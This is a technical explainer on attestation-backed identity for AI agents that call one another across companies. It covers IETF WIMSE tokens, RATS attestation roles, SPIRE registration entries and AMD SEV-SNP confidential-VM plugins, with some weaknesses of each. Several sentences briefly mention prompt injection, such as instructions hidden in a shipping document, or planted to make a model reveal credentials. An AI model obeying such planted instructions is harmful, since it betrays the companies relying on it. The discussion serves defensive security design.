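# Attestation-backed workload identity and credentials for AI agents that call one another

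## What identity, attestation and measurement each prove

An AI agent is a service that uses a model to choose and carry out steps, including calls to tools and to other AI agents. Companies increasingly run AI agents as network services, and one company's agent may call another's. AI agents that authenticate to and call one another form an agent mesh, and each call from one service to the next is a hop. At every hop, the two sides exchange credentials, which in their simplest form are signed data that tie a name to a cryptographic key. An attestation-backed credential adds signed facts about the software that holds the key.

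Suppose agent A, which buys parts for a manufacturer, asks agent B at a freight company to arrange a shipment. B sends its prompts to a model that a provider hosts. To finish the job, B asks agent C, at a customs broker, to file a declaration. A is about to give B order data and act on its answers, so A's owners want to know which code and which model produce those answers. The customs broker wants to know whom B is acting for, which could be A, another customer, or nobody. None of these companies can log in to another's machines to check.

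### Who is calling, what is running, and whether it behaves

People who ask for "trust" between AI agents often want to know who is calling, what software the caller is running, or whether that software behaves well.

A digital signature can show who is calling if the recipient already knows whose key made it. It doesn't settle the other two questions. Mihalcea (2026) points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate, because the intruder can use the server's key.

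A measurement can establish what software is running. It is a cryptographic hash of code, configuration or data, taken and recorded by another component so that the result does not rely on the software's own report. A matching hash shows only that B runs the expected code, including any flaws in it. It does not show whether B's model will obey instructions hidden in a shipping document.

Evaluators have to judge whether a system behaves well by testing it, attacking it or reading its code, and they can only examine a sample of cases. Measurement helps only by letting A check that B runs the build an evaluator tested and not a later one, which requires the evaluator to publish that build's hash.

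### Hashes, tokens and keys

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A hash of model weights therefore identifies exactly those weights, but a reader needs the file or a list of known hashes to tell which weights they are.

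The holder of a private key signs data by computing a value that anyone with the matching public key can check. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a common container for signed data. It consists of a header, a set of named claims and a signature, encoded as text and joined by dots. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed those claims and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the claims are true.

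A certificate is an identity credential, signed by an issuer, that binds a public key to a name. The recipient accepts it only if the signature leads back to a trust anchor, a key the recipient stored in advance. Web servers use certificates in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When both sides present a certificate, the protocol is called mutual TLS.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including someone who copied one from a log file. Proof of possession prevents this. The token contains a public key, and whoever presents the token must sign fresh data with the matching private key, which never leaves its owner.

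The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, is drafting a token of this kind for workloads, which are running pieces of software that need their own identity. The draft, *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), defines the Workload Identity Token (WIT), a JWT that an identity server issues. Its `sub` claim holds exactly one workload name, `exp` holds an expiry time, typically hours away, and `cnf` holds the workload's public key. In the draft's example, the name is `wimse://example.com/specific-workload` and the token lasts one hour. The `example.com` part is the trust domain, a set of systems under common security controls. The recipient checks the token's signature against the keys it has stored for that domain. If it instead fetched keys from an address inside the token, it would accept tokens from anyone able to run a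 server.

The draft forbids using a WIT as a bearer token, so the caller also signs a Workload Proof Token (WPT). *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies it as a second JWT, valid for minutes or seconds, that contains the recipient's address (`aud`), a unique identifier (`jti`) and a SHA-256 hash of the WIT (`wth`). The recipient checks the signature with the public key inside the WIT, then checks the address, the expiry and the hash, and preferably that it has not seen the identifier before. The WPT now goes in HTTP's Authorization header, which has room for only one credential. The March 2026 revision gave the WPT its own header and allowed a bearer token alongside it, but Campbell and Schwenkschuster dropped this because a recipient that honours both gets only the security of the weaker one.

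### What the WIT and WPT leave open

The pair authenticates a caller by name, but the recipient must still compare that name with the one it expects, because a valid signature shows only that the peer belongs to a trust domain. Campbell and colleagues note that proof of possession shows that the peer holds the key but does not prove the identity itself. If twenty copies of B run under one name, C cannot tell from the name alone which copy called.

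The WPT does not cover the request body, which matters at least as much as the caller's name for AI agents because it contains the task. In the draft's example, the body is a one-line instruction, and a malicious proxy that decrypts the traffic could replace the instruction without invalidating either token. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* includes an alternative proof, built on HTTP signatures, that protects the request and optionally the response.

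In the drafts' message flow, the WIT identifies the caller. When A calls B, B receives A's WIT, and A recognises B by the certificate B presents in TLS. When B calls C, C receives B's WIT, which does not name A. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) puts the original requester's identity in a separate "security context" that services pass along the chain, often as its own token. The WPT can include a hash of that token, which ties the two together for one request.

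The basic flow in the credentials draft is for two workloads in the same trust domain. A, B and C belong to different companies and are in three separate domains, so each recipient needs the other domain's keys beforehand. The companies must arrange a secure channel for exchanging those keys, because the draft doesn't specify one.

The WIT draft defines no claims that describe code or a model. An issuer may add claims, and the working group's charter calls for tokens that can carry platform attestation. But Campbell and colleagues warn recipients not to infer from a WIT alone that its key belongs to a measured runtime. The certificate form of the credential is further along in practice because it matches the certificates already widely used in SPIFFE, an open standard for naming workloads. SPIFFE's support for the WIT is still in beta.

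### Attesters, Verifiers and relying parties

Remote attestation is the standard way to send one machine's measurements to a party elsewhere. The IETF's terms for it come from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which divides the work into roles. The Attester is the system being examined, here the machine that runs B. It produces Evidence, which consists of signed measurements and other facts about itself. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and signs a conclusion, the Attestation Result. The Relying Party, here A, reads that result and decides whether to trust B with the job. To appraise a measurement, the Verifier compares it with a Reference Value, a known-good hash that typically comes from the maker of the hardware or software. The Verifier also needs an Endorsement, usually from the chip's manufacturer, that the hardware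 measures and signs correctly.

Within the attester, a component must not be able to tamper with the component that measures it. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate this with a computer starting up. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel before starting that, and the kernel could do the same for an application. No layer may alter the record of its own hash. If the kernel starts B's program without hashing it first, the Evidence describes a healthy kernel but contains nothing about B.

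Evidence differs between chip vendors, and a draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise it. With a Verifier, A only has to recognise one signer and can read a vendor-neutral result, but A now depends on the Verifier's competence and independence. RFC 9334 lets one organisation hold several roles, so the freight company could run B, publish B's reference values and operate the Verifier. A would then be relying on little more than the freight company's word. A relying party can demand that the Verifier attest to its own software first, which guards against a hacked Verifier but does little against a biased one.

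### The passport and the background check

An Attestation Result can reach A in two ways. In the passport model, B sends its Evidence to the Verifier, receives the result, and shows it to A and later to other callers. In the background-check model, B gives its Evidence to A, which forwards it unread to the Verifier and receives the result directly from the Verifier.

The passport model suits a busy mesh better because B can reuse a result and A need not reach the freight company's Verifier during a call. However, the result may describe B as it was some hours ago. Mihalcea regards the background check as essential where freshness matters most, but notes that it reduces privacy because the Verifier learns that A is dealing with B, and when. With this check, A may also receive detailed Evidence about the freight company's systems, which the company might prefer to keep private.

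Whichever route the result takes, someone must be able to tell new Evidence from old. Timestamps work if the attester has a clock that others can trust, but many attesters don't. The common substitute is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the appraising party sends and the attester includes in what it signs. A returned nonce proves that the signature is new, but the signed hashes may still date from the last restart.

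### What a TEE measures at launch

Evidence about a program running in someone else's data centre is reliable only if the operator cannot tamper with whatever measures the program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a program or virtual machine from its host and can sign measurements of it. A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. At launch, the TEE hashes the initial contents, such as the firmware and, depending on the set-up, the kernel and the application. It later signs that hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses. Without breaking the hardware, the operator cannot launch different contents and get the same signed hash.

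A launch measurement doesn't cover files that the program loads after launch, unless software already in the measurement hashes each file and adds the hash to the record. This matters more for AI agents than for most software because, as Mihalcea observes, an agent's model, tools and prompt template can change independently of its program image, and usually change more often than the platform underneath. The freight company could rewrite B's prompt every morning without changing the launch hash. An attacker who takes over B's process at runtime would not change it either.

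Repeating attestation helps only if the new Evidence contains measurements of the parts that change. Even then, a gap remains between each check and the next use, and Mihalcea knows of no current system that closes it.

B's model is harder to verify because it runs on a model provider's machines. A TEE around B can measure the code that calls the provider, and perhaps a configuration file containing the model's name, but not the weights in the provider's memory. Evidence about the weights would have to come from the provider's hardware, and B would need a way to pass it to A.

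Genuine Evidence can also come from the wrong machine. An attacker might run an unmeasured copy of B and relay Evidence from a sound copy to A. Key binding defends against this by proving that the key used in the call is the one the attested system holds. Usually the TEE includes the public key, or a hash of it, in the Evidence it signs. Mihalcea considers it paramount to bind Evidence to the specific connection in this way, and cites CVE-2026-33697, a high-severity vulnerability from 2026, as an example of what can happen without such binding.

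### Five parts of a useful claim

If A is to rely on a claim about B's code or model, the claim has to contain, or lead A reliably to, five things:

1. The thing measured, as a hash of particular weights, a program image or a prompt file. A product name will not do, since its owner can put new weights behind it at any time.
2. The measurer, which must be something that B cannot control, together with a reason to believe it.
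3. The time of the measurement, which may be much earlier than the time of the signature.
4. The key to which the claim belongs, so that A can match it to the connection it is using.
5. The reference value, and who supplied it. A hash with nothing to compare it with tells A only whether B has changed since last time.

Suppose B sends A a signed token claiming that B uses version 4 of the provider's model. The token provides the key and perhaps a signing time, but it names the model instead of giving its hash, B is describing itself, and A has no reference value for comparison. An Attestation Result for B's confidential VM can pass on all five counts for B's code. It fails on the first count for the model, because nobody has measured the weights.

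## How SPIRE gives a service its identity

SPIRE is open-source identity software that decides which process gets which name under SPIFFE, the workload-naming standard. Every workload has a SPIFFE ID, such as `spiffe://freight.example/booking/b` for the freight company's AI agent B. Here `freight.example` is the trust domain, and `/booking/b` identifies the workload within it. The credential that carries the ID is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), which can be a certificate or a JWT.

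The SPIRE Server holds the trust domain's signing keys and the rules for which workload may have which name. Every machine that hosts workloads also runs a SPIRE Agent, a background program (unrelated to AI agents) that checks local processes and gives them their credentials.

Suppose the freight company runs B in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a cluster of machines, chooses which machine runs it. B starts without any password or key. SPIRE first determines which machine is requesting identities and then which process on that machine is B.

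### Proving the machine

A SPIRE Agent that has just started must prove to the server which machine it is on. This step is node attestation, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* and SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describe several kinds of proof, including these:

- A cloud identity document. The cloud provider gives each virtual machine a statement of which machine it is. On AWS, the server calls an AWS interface to validate the document and can look up further facts, such as the machine's tags.
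- A key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip attached to the machine. The SPIRE Agent proves that it can use the key in that chip.
- A Kubernetes token. The cluster issues a service account token to the SPIRE Agent, and the server asks Kubernetes whether the token is valid.
- A join token. The server generates a secret that works once, and an administrator passes it to the SPIRE Agent at start-up.

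These proofs differ in strength. A join token shows only that whoever started the SPIRE Agent had the token, while a TPM key identifies one physical chip. None of the four contains a hash of the software on the machine.

If the proof holds, the server issues the SPIRE Agent its own SVID and sends it the registration entries it may serve. A registration entry maps a SPIFFE ID to a set of selectors, the properties a workload must have to receive that ID from SPIRE. Each entry also names a parent, which is either a specific SPIRE Agent or a group of machines. The server sends each SPIRE Agent only the entries that belong under it, so an intruder who takes over one machine can get the identities meant for that machine but not the rest of the company's.

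The SPIRE Agent then creates keys for those entries, sends the server a signing request for each, and stores the signed SVIDs, all before any workload asks for one. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020), written for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, instead describes the agent generating the key only when a container asks. Because the agent now does this work in advance, a workload waits only for the local check.

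### Identifying the process

B requests its identity over a Unix domain socket, which only processes on the same machine can use. It presents no credential because it doesn't have one yet. Segat (2026) points out in *Federating Trust Perimeters* that SPIRE leaves this interface unauthenticated by design, and that a SPIRE Agent and its workloads must therefore share a host.

The SPIRE Agent gets the caller's process ID from the operating system's kernel, so B cannot pose as another process just by giving a false ID. The agent passes the ID to plugins called workload attestors. The Unix plugin reads the kernel's information about the process, such as its user and group. The Kubernetes plugin queries the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on that machine, for the container's image, service account and namespace (a named division of the cluster). An operator can combine plugins,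 for example to require both a certain Unix group and a certain container image.

The plugins return their findings as selectors. An entry matches when the plugins have found every selector in it, and the SPIRE Agent then gives B the stored SVID and its private key. B also receives a trust bundle, the set of public keys it needs to check other workloads' SVIDs.

The SPIRE Agent holds a copy of that private key because B did not generate it. If two instances of B run on the same machine, both match the same entry and receive the same certificate and key.

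### A registration entry for B

Vega gives the example of a payments service on AWS that must meet four conditions: a machine in a certain security group, a certain Kubernetes namespace, a certain service account, and a container started from an image with a certain ID. An entry for B could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
Parent ID:  spiffe://freight.example/cluster/prod
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://freight.example/booking/b
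Selectors:  k8s:ns:booking
            k8s:sa:b
            k8s:container-image:registry.freight.example/b@sha256:4f1c...
            unix:sha256:9a7e...
```

The parent is a name that a separate entry gives to every machine in the production cluster, so B can run on any of them. The first two selectors require the `booking` namespace and the service account `b`. They identify B by how the cluster's administrators have deployed it, not by its code.

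The third selector requires an exact container image, identified by its digest, a hash that covers every file in the image, including B's program. SPIRE also accepts a tag such as `b:latest` here, but a tag is much weaker because the image's publisher can move it to a different image.

The SPIRE Agent computes the fourth selector itself by hashing the process's executable file. This option is off by default. It works well if B is a single compiled program. If B is a Python program, the executable is the Python interpreter, so every other program that uses the same interpreter build has the same hash. The image digest is then the only selector that covers B's own code.

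The SPIRE Agent gets the digest through the kubelet, and no hardware signs it. Someone with full control of the machine could replace the kubelet or the SPIRE Agent and obtain B's identity for another program. Vega also warns that, as configured for Kubernetes at the time, the SPIRE Agent did not check that it was talking to the real kubelet, although operators could turn this check on.

Exact digests also need upkeep, because every release of B has a new digest and needs a new entry. The freight company would probably have its release system write these entries. An operator can avoid this by leaving out both hashes, but SPIRE will then give B's name to any image that runs under the service account.

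### What the SVID contains

The usual SVID is an X.509 certificate, the kind that web servers use. B's has these main fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject alternative name | `spiffe://freight.example/booking/b`, the only SPIFFE ID in the certificate |
| Subject | A generic entry with "SPIRE" as the organisation |
| Issuer | The freight company's signing authority |
| Serial number | A number that identifies this certificate |
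| Validity | Start and end times, about an hour apart by default |
| Public key | The counterpart of the private key that B received |
| Key usage | Permission to sign as a TLS client or server, but not to issue certificates |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over all the other fields |

The JWT form holds the SPIFFE ID in `sub`, the intended recipient in `aud` and an expiry time in `exp`. The JWT is a bearer token, so Vega recommends the certificate wherever possible and the JWT only where a proxy between the two workloads would break a direct TLS connection.

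Neither form contains the selectors. They stay in the freight company's server and its SPIRE Agents, along with the record of how each machine proved itself. If the company deleted both hashes from B's entry, B's next certificate would have the same fields as its current one, and A could not detect the change. In the IETF's terms, the company's SPIRE installation acts as the Verifier and also stores the reference values, and A receives a name instead of an Attestation Result.

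### Changing B without changing its image

The entry above is about as strict as SPIRE's ordinary selectors allow. If a developer changes B's program and builds a new image, the digest no longer matches and a new copy of B gets no SVID. But parts of an AI agent are often stored outside the image, and changing those parts doesn't change the digest, so a new copy of B still gets an SVID.

Suppose B also runs a small model to read scanned shipping documents. Because weights files are large, the company keeps the model's weights on a shared disk, and B loads them at start-up. If someone replaces the file, SPIRE still issues the usual SVID, because the namespace, service account, image and executable haven't changed. SPIRE would detect the change only if the company had built the weights into the image.

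**The system prompt.** B's standing instructions are in a configuration file that Kubernetes places in the container when it starts. If an employee adds a line telling B to prefer one customs broker, every selector still matches. Docker deployments have a partial remedy, because SPIFFE's documentation describes a selector that matches the value of an environment variable. The company could put the prompt's hash in such a variable and require it in the entry. But SPIRE would check only the variable, so B could still load a different prompt unless its code checks the prompt against the hash.

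B sends most of its work to a model hosted by a provider. If the provider puts new weights behind the same model name, the change leaves no trace on B's machine. If the freight company switches to a cheaper model in B's settings, that might alter a file or a variable. A selector on the variable could detect the switch, but only as a change of name.

SPIRE would also miss an intruder who takes control of B's process after it starts. The SPIRE Agent examines the process when it connects, then sends renewed certificates over that connection, which SPIRE's client libraries normally keep open. A hijacked B can therefore keep receiving new certificates, even though a stolen key would stop working within about an hour, when its certificate expires.

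SPIRE verifies that the right container was running under the right account when the workload requested its identity. If the workload is an AI agent, its model and prompt can both change without affecting that check. Vega's assessment lists as a design goal that every workload is "continuously verified for integrity", which overstates what SPIRE verifies for an agent.

### What a partner company learns

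The manufacturer that runs A has its own trust domain, `parts.example`. SPIRE's federation feature provides the key exchange that the WIT draft leaves to the companies. Each company publishes its trust bundle at a web address, and the other company's administrators configure their server with that address and the trust domain it belongs to.

Segat describes two ways to secure the download. With `https_web`, the address has an ordinary web certificate, so the manufacturer can fetch the keys without any earlier exchange. With `https_spiffe`, the address has an SVID, which the manufacturer can check only with the bundle it is trying to download, so someone has to deliver the first copy by another route. This makes setup harder, but the exchange no longer depends on public certificate authorities. The choice matters because, as Vega notes, an attacker who tampers with a workload's trust bundle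 can create identities that the workload will accept.

Once A has received the freight company's keys from its SPIRE Agent, A and B can connect by mutual TLS, and each keeps its own SPIFFE ID. A uses those keys only to verify names under `freight.example`, so the freight company cannot issue names in the manufacturer's domain.

The companies exchange only keys. A learns from B's certificate that the freight company's server assigned this name to this key, probably within the last hour. A doesn't learn which selectors B matched, or whether B's machine proved its identity with a TPM or a join token. Segat adds that SPIRE federation trusts a whole domain, so A will accept the certificate of even a test server at the freight company unless A also checks for B's full name.

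Even with that check, A depends on the freight company's administrators, who can register any program as B. Anyone who breaks into the server's database can do the same, and Vega lists such a break-in among the main risks.

### The case for treating AI agents as workloads

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents should use this identity system with little change. In their IETF draft, known as AIMS after the "Agent Identity Management System" it describes, they define an AI agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a large language model and a set of tools until it reaches a stopping condition. Such a workload needs a name, a credential and a way to prove that it holds a key, and SPIFFE and the WIMSE drafts already provide all three. They warn that separate schemes for AI agents would duplicate that work and might not interoperate.

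Many AI agents now log in with API keys, which are bearer secrets that often last a long time and are hard to replace. SPIRE instead issues credentials that expire and renew automatically. This suits software that, according to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, mostly runs for seconds or minutes at a time, because nobody could issue credentials by hand at that rate. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth, the common framework for delegated access, together in production.

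AIMS requires each AI agent to have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID, and a credential with an explicit expiry time. It also forbids giving the model access to any credentials, because an attacker who plants instructions in the model's input could get the model to reveal them. This rule is sound, and SPIRE makes it easy to follow because B's program can hold the key and open the connections while the model receives only text.

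The same separation limits what the identity covers. In the draft's diagram, the model is outside the workload, as a service that the AI agent calls and logs in to. The identifier therefore belongs to the program that calls the model, and B remains the same workload however often it switches model providers.

AIMS also leaves open how much anyone must check before issuing a credential. In the first version, from March 2026, Kasselman and colleagues made attestation a separate layer and compared it to the identity checks people go through when opening an account. By July they had moved it into credential provisioning and called it "posture assessment". The assessment can use TEE evidence, software measurements, Kubernetes metadata or the operator's own assertions, and the draft requires no particular mechanism, evidence format or Verifier. One AI agent's credential could therefore be based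 on a hardware measurement and another's only on its operator's assertions, and both would comply with the draft. A credential may carry attestation evidence to the recipient, but doesn't have to.

That flexibility probably makes AIMS easier to adopt, but it leaves A with little to rely on beyond the name. The IETF's WIMSE working group later adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 had replaced it with a working-group document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`.

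### Who controls the infrastructure

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) doubts that SPIRE can serve AI agents that work across company borders. To attest a workload, SPIRE has to know and control the infrastructure the workload runs on. An agent that deals with other companies needs an identity that a third party can verify without seeing the host. South also wants the identity to include facts about the model, its version and its capabilities, so that a recipient can judge the risk.

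Federation addresses part of this. A can verify B's certificate using only the freight company's public keys, without access to its machines. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic employee, builds on AIMS and takes a similar approach for platforms that host many AI agents per customer. The platform runs an issuer for each customer. The issuer signs a JWT, which the AI agent exchanges for an access token. The company receiving the request sets up trust in the issuer once, using its published metadata and keys.

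In both designs the identity is portable but the attestation behind it is not, so the recipient still has to trust the issuer's account of what it checked. South is right about that, and Segat reaches the same conclusion on technical grounds, since attesting a workload means observing it, and only a SPIRE Agent on the same host can do that. Segat still considers SPIRE the best base to build on, and would add remote attestation so that A could base its decision on one particular workload. The companies would use a shared ledger to record which Verifiers they all accept. Segat has not built this system and expects remote attestation to be perhaps the hardest part.

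South suggests recording facts about the model in an "enhanced service account", an ordinary workload identity with extra fields such as `agent_model` and `agent_version`, and expects companies to adopt this pattern first. SPIRE could issue these identities. The fields would be useful for logging and for simple rules, such as refusing a model version with a known fault. However, none of the selectors tested above can verify these fields, so A would have only the freight company's description of B.

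The company could also put B's image digest in the SPIFFE ID, since it chooses the ID's path. A would then see the digest, but would still have to trust the company that it was correct, and the ID would change with every release. AIMS advises against unstable IDs because access rules and audit records depend on the ID staying the same.

### A valid identity in front of a compromised model

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that an AI agent can present a correctly issued SVID while running a compromised model or running on a machine that someone has tampered with. This problem would remain even if A and B belonged to the same company. Otsuka and colleagues argue more broadly that all current mechanisms authenticate the container but not the weights, the system prompt or the intent behind the next tool call. The test above supports this for the weights and prompt,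 except that SPIRE does cover whatever the company builds into the image.

Vega says SPIRE handles only authentication and leaves decisions about access to other software. That is a fair defense of SPIRE's developers, but A may still take a valid certificate as proof of more than it shows. AIMS limits some of the damage. A compromised model that cannot reach B's keys cannot leak them, and the draft requires audit logs and has services cut back access when they receive a warning. However, the model can still misuse any tool that B is allowed to call.

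Kurtz and Krawiecka propose hardware attestation as a remedy. If B ran in a confidential VM that measured the weights as B loaded them, attestation would expose the swapped file on the shared disk, but not a change at B's model provider. They acknowledge that it also cannot guarantee B's behaviour, because an AI agent's actions depend on reasoning that nobody can fully specify when taking the measurement.

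They would introduce hardware attestation only after a company has inventoried its AI agents and deployed SPIFFE and SPIRE, since a measurement has little value if nobody knows which agent it belongs to or who is responsible for that agent. SPIRE can support this addition because its plugins can supply new kinds of selector, including hardware measurements.

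## SPIRE on confidential virtual machines

The proofs SPIRE usually uses to identify the machine a SPIRE Agent runs on contain no hash of that machine's software. A group at the Federal University of Campina Grande in Brazil wrote a node attestation plugin that adds one. It relies on SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD server processors that encrypts a virtual machine's memory, stops the host from altering it, and signs a measurement of what the machine started with. The first version, from 2023, ran only on the group's own servers and needed patches to the software that launches virtual machines. *Interoperable node integrity verification for confidential machines based on AMD SEV-SNP* (Pontes, Silva and colleagues, 2024) extended the plugin to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Both versions are research prototypes with early results.

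### From a signed report to a selector

Suppose the freight company moves B into a confidential VM and runs the SPIRE Agent inside the same VM. The SPIRE Server stays on a separate machine that the company trusts. In the plugin's simplest form, B's VM gets its identity as follows:

1. The host loads the VM's initial contents into memory, and a secure processor on the AMD chip hashes them. This hash is the launch measurement.
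2. The SPIRE Agent contacts the server, which sends back a nonce.
3. The SPIRE Agent asks the secure processor for an attestation report. The report contains the launch measurement, the firmware version, the VM's policy settings and 64 bytes that the requester can fill, which is where the nonce goes. The secure processor signs the report with a key that no software can read.
4. The SPIRE Agent sends the server the report and the certificate for the signing key.
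5. The server follows the certificate chain up to AMD's root, looks for the key on AMD's revocation list, and checks the signature and the nonce.
6. The plugin turns fields of the report into selectors.

AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* describes two kinds of signing key. On a machine dedicated to one customer, the key is unique to the chip. On shared machines, AMD issues the key to AWS, which can load it into many chips. A selector based on the signing key may therefore identify either one processor or only a cloud provider.

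The freight company needs two registration entries to make B's identity depend on the measurement. They could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
Machine entry
  SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://freight.example/cvm/booking
  Selectors:  amd_sev_snp:measurement:c07d...

Workload entry
  Parent ID:  spiffe://freight.example/cvm/booking
  SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://freight.example/booking/b
  Selectors:  k8s:ns:booking
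              k8s:sa:b
              k8s:container-image:registry.freight.example/b@sha256:4f1c...
```

The first entry gives a name to any machine with the right launch measurement. The second allows B's identity only on a machine with that name. If someone alters the measured firmware, the machine doesn't get the name, its SPIRE Agent never receives B's entry, and B gets no SVID.

Other selectors cover the VM's policy, such as whether it permits debugging, which would let the host read its memory. Firmware versions are harder because SPIRE only tests whether a selector matches exactly. Google Cloud fixed a vulnerability in its SEV-SNP machines in April 2026, and after such a fix an operator would want to require a minimum version. SPIFFE's *SIG-SPIRE* meeting notes record that Andrey Brito, who co-wrote the plugin, asked for numeric comparisons. The notes describe a possible workaround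 in which the plugin looks up the version and reports a label such as "outdated".

### What the launch measurement covers

On its own servers, the Brazilian group could extend the launch measurement to the kernel and the initrd, a small initial disk that the kernel uses to find and open the real one. Cloud customers have to accept whatever the provider includes. Pontes and colleagues found these differences in 2024:

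| Platform | In the launch measurement | Can the customer recompute it? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Firmware | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Firmware | No, the source code is unavailable |
| Azure | Firmware and virtual TPM | No, the source code is unavailable |
| Own servers | Firmware, kernel and initrd | Yes |
| Own servers with a measured virtual TPM | Firmware and virtual TPM | Yes |

A virtual TPM is a software version of the security chip. If the launch measurement covers its code, the virtual TPM can hash the kernel and initrd as they load. In this set-up, the AMD report is generated at start-up, so it can't contain the server's nonce. It contains a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, and the virtual TPM signs the nonce with the matching private key. This worked on the group's own servers, but Azure's virtual TPM did not measure the kernel or the initrd because of the way Azure starts its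 machines.

On AWS, the hash doesn't cover the SPIRE Agent, the kernel or anything on B's disk. Pontes and colleagues note that such a measurement can't distinguish two disk images on the same type of machine. A stranger who rents the same type of machine could therefore produce the hash in the machine entry above, and that entry alone would admit the stranger's machine. AWS's documentation still describes the measurement as covering initial memory and processor state, and as something customers can use to validate the "initial boot code".

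The obvious remedy is to also require the cloud's identity document, which shows the machine's account and disk image. However, a SPIRE Agent can use only one node attestor at a time, according to SPIFFE's *Extend SPIRE*. Pontes and colleagues therefore wrote a "hybrid" plugin that runs several attestors and merges their selectors. The security consultancy ControlPlane instead modified SPIRE's existing AWS plugin. Its *Take Zero Trust to the Next Level with Confidential Virtual Machines* describes a design in which the server first checks the AWS identity document, then sends a nonce and checks the AMD report. A new selector, `aws_iid:measurements`, holds the launch measurement.

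Both designs again require trusting AWS for everything the hardware doesn't measure. They also depend on the plugin that reads the identity document. In April 2026 SPIFFE fixed a flaw in the standard AWS plugin that let anyone who controlled one AWS virtual machine impersonate any other during node attestation. A hybrid set-up with that flaw would still have required a genuine AMD report, but an attacker could have obtained one by renting a machine of the right type. A month later SPIFFE fixed a similar flaw in its Azure plugin.

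### Why the SPIRE Agent belongs inside the TEE

If B runs in a TEE but the SPIRE Agent runs on the host, the host supplies the facts that identify B. A dishonest host could then obtain B's SVID for a different program or read the SPIRE Agent's copy of B's private key, even though the TEE protects B's data.

Pontes and colleagues see two options under this threat model. A workload can attest itself directly to its SPIRE Agent, as in an earlier plugin for Intel's SGX hardware, or SPIRE can attest the whole operating system that the SPIRE Agent relies on. They chose the second, which needs no changes to B's program but works only where the hardware evidence covers the kernel and the SPIRE Agent. On AWS, the host can't read the memory of a SPIRE Agent running inside the VM, but the server has no hardware proof of which SPIRE Agent it is talking to.

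In the threat model, the attacker controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor that runs the virtual machines, and the cloud platform. The SPIRE Server and its operator are fully trusted. The model excludes side-channel attacks, denial of service, and attacks that restore old data to a disk.

They do consider a relay attack, in which an attacker places an ordinary VM between the real server and a genuine confidential VM. The ordinary VM poses as a SPIRE Agent to the server and as the server to the confidential VM. It forwards the server's nonce to the confidential VM, returns the signed report to the server, and collects SVIDs meant for protected workloads. The SIG-SPIRE notes describe this problem by calling the report "effectively a bearer token".

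Their defence is to put the SPIRE Agent's configuration, including the server's address and certificates, in the initrd. The genuine VM will then answer only the real server, and changing the configuration changes the launch measurement. This is sound on the group's own servers, but it fails on the public clouds in the table if the server relies on the AMD report alone, because none of those reports covers the initrd.

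Key binding would be a more direct defence, and could be done by putting a hash of the SPIRE Agent's public key in the report's free bytes along with the nonce. This is awkward in SPIRE. In late 2024, jzeng4, a user trying to bind keys to a TPM, reported that a node attestation plugin can't access the certificate request, so it can't check which key SPIRE is about to certify. The workaround was to combine two plugins, one for attestation and one for managing keys.

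### Bringing a weights file under the measurement

A verified disk can detect a change to the weights of B's document-reading model that ordinary selectors miss. Pontes and colleagues don't discuss model weights, but their method of starting a VM would protect a weights file like any other file on the disk.

The initrd contains the SPIRE Agent and a small program that only fetches the disk's decryption key. The agent attests to the SPIRE Server, and the program receives an SVID and presents it to a key server. If the SVID contains the right name, the key server releases the key. The initrd then opens the encrypted disk and switches on dm-verity, a Linux module that checks the disk's blocks against stored hashes. If the host had altered the disk, the VM would not start.

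This arrangement protects the freight company from its cloud provider. It protects A less, because the key server holds both the key and the metadata for each disk. The same initrd, with the same launch measurement, can therefore start VMs with different disks. The company could register a disk with new weights, and B's machine would still match its entry.

To make the launch measurement depend on the weights, the company would have to build the disk's dm-verity root hash into the initrd. This adds only a few bytes, because dm-verity condenses the hashes of all the disk's blocks into that one hash. New weights would then change the root hash, the initrd and the launch measurement, and SPIRE would not issue B's identity until someone updated the machine entry. B's prompt and tool settings could go on the same disk, but any change to the disk would require a restart and an updated entry, which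 is a burden if someone edits the prompt every day.

The chain holds only if the hardware evidence covers the initrd, and in 2024 it did so only on the company's own servers. B must also load its weights only from the verified disk, so the company has to check B's code and pin its image digest. If B runs the model on a GPU, the weights leave the memory that AMD's report covers, so the GPU needs its own attestation.

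### Boot times and overhead

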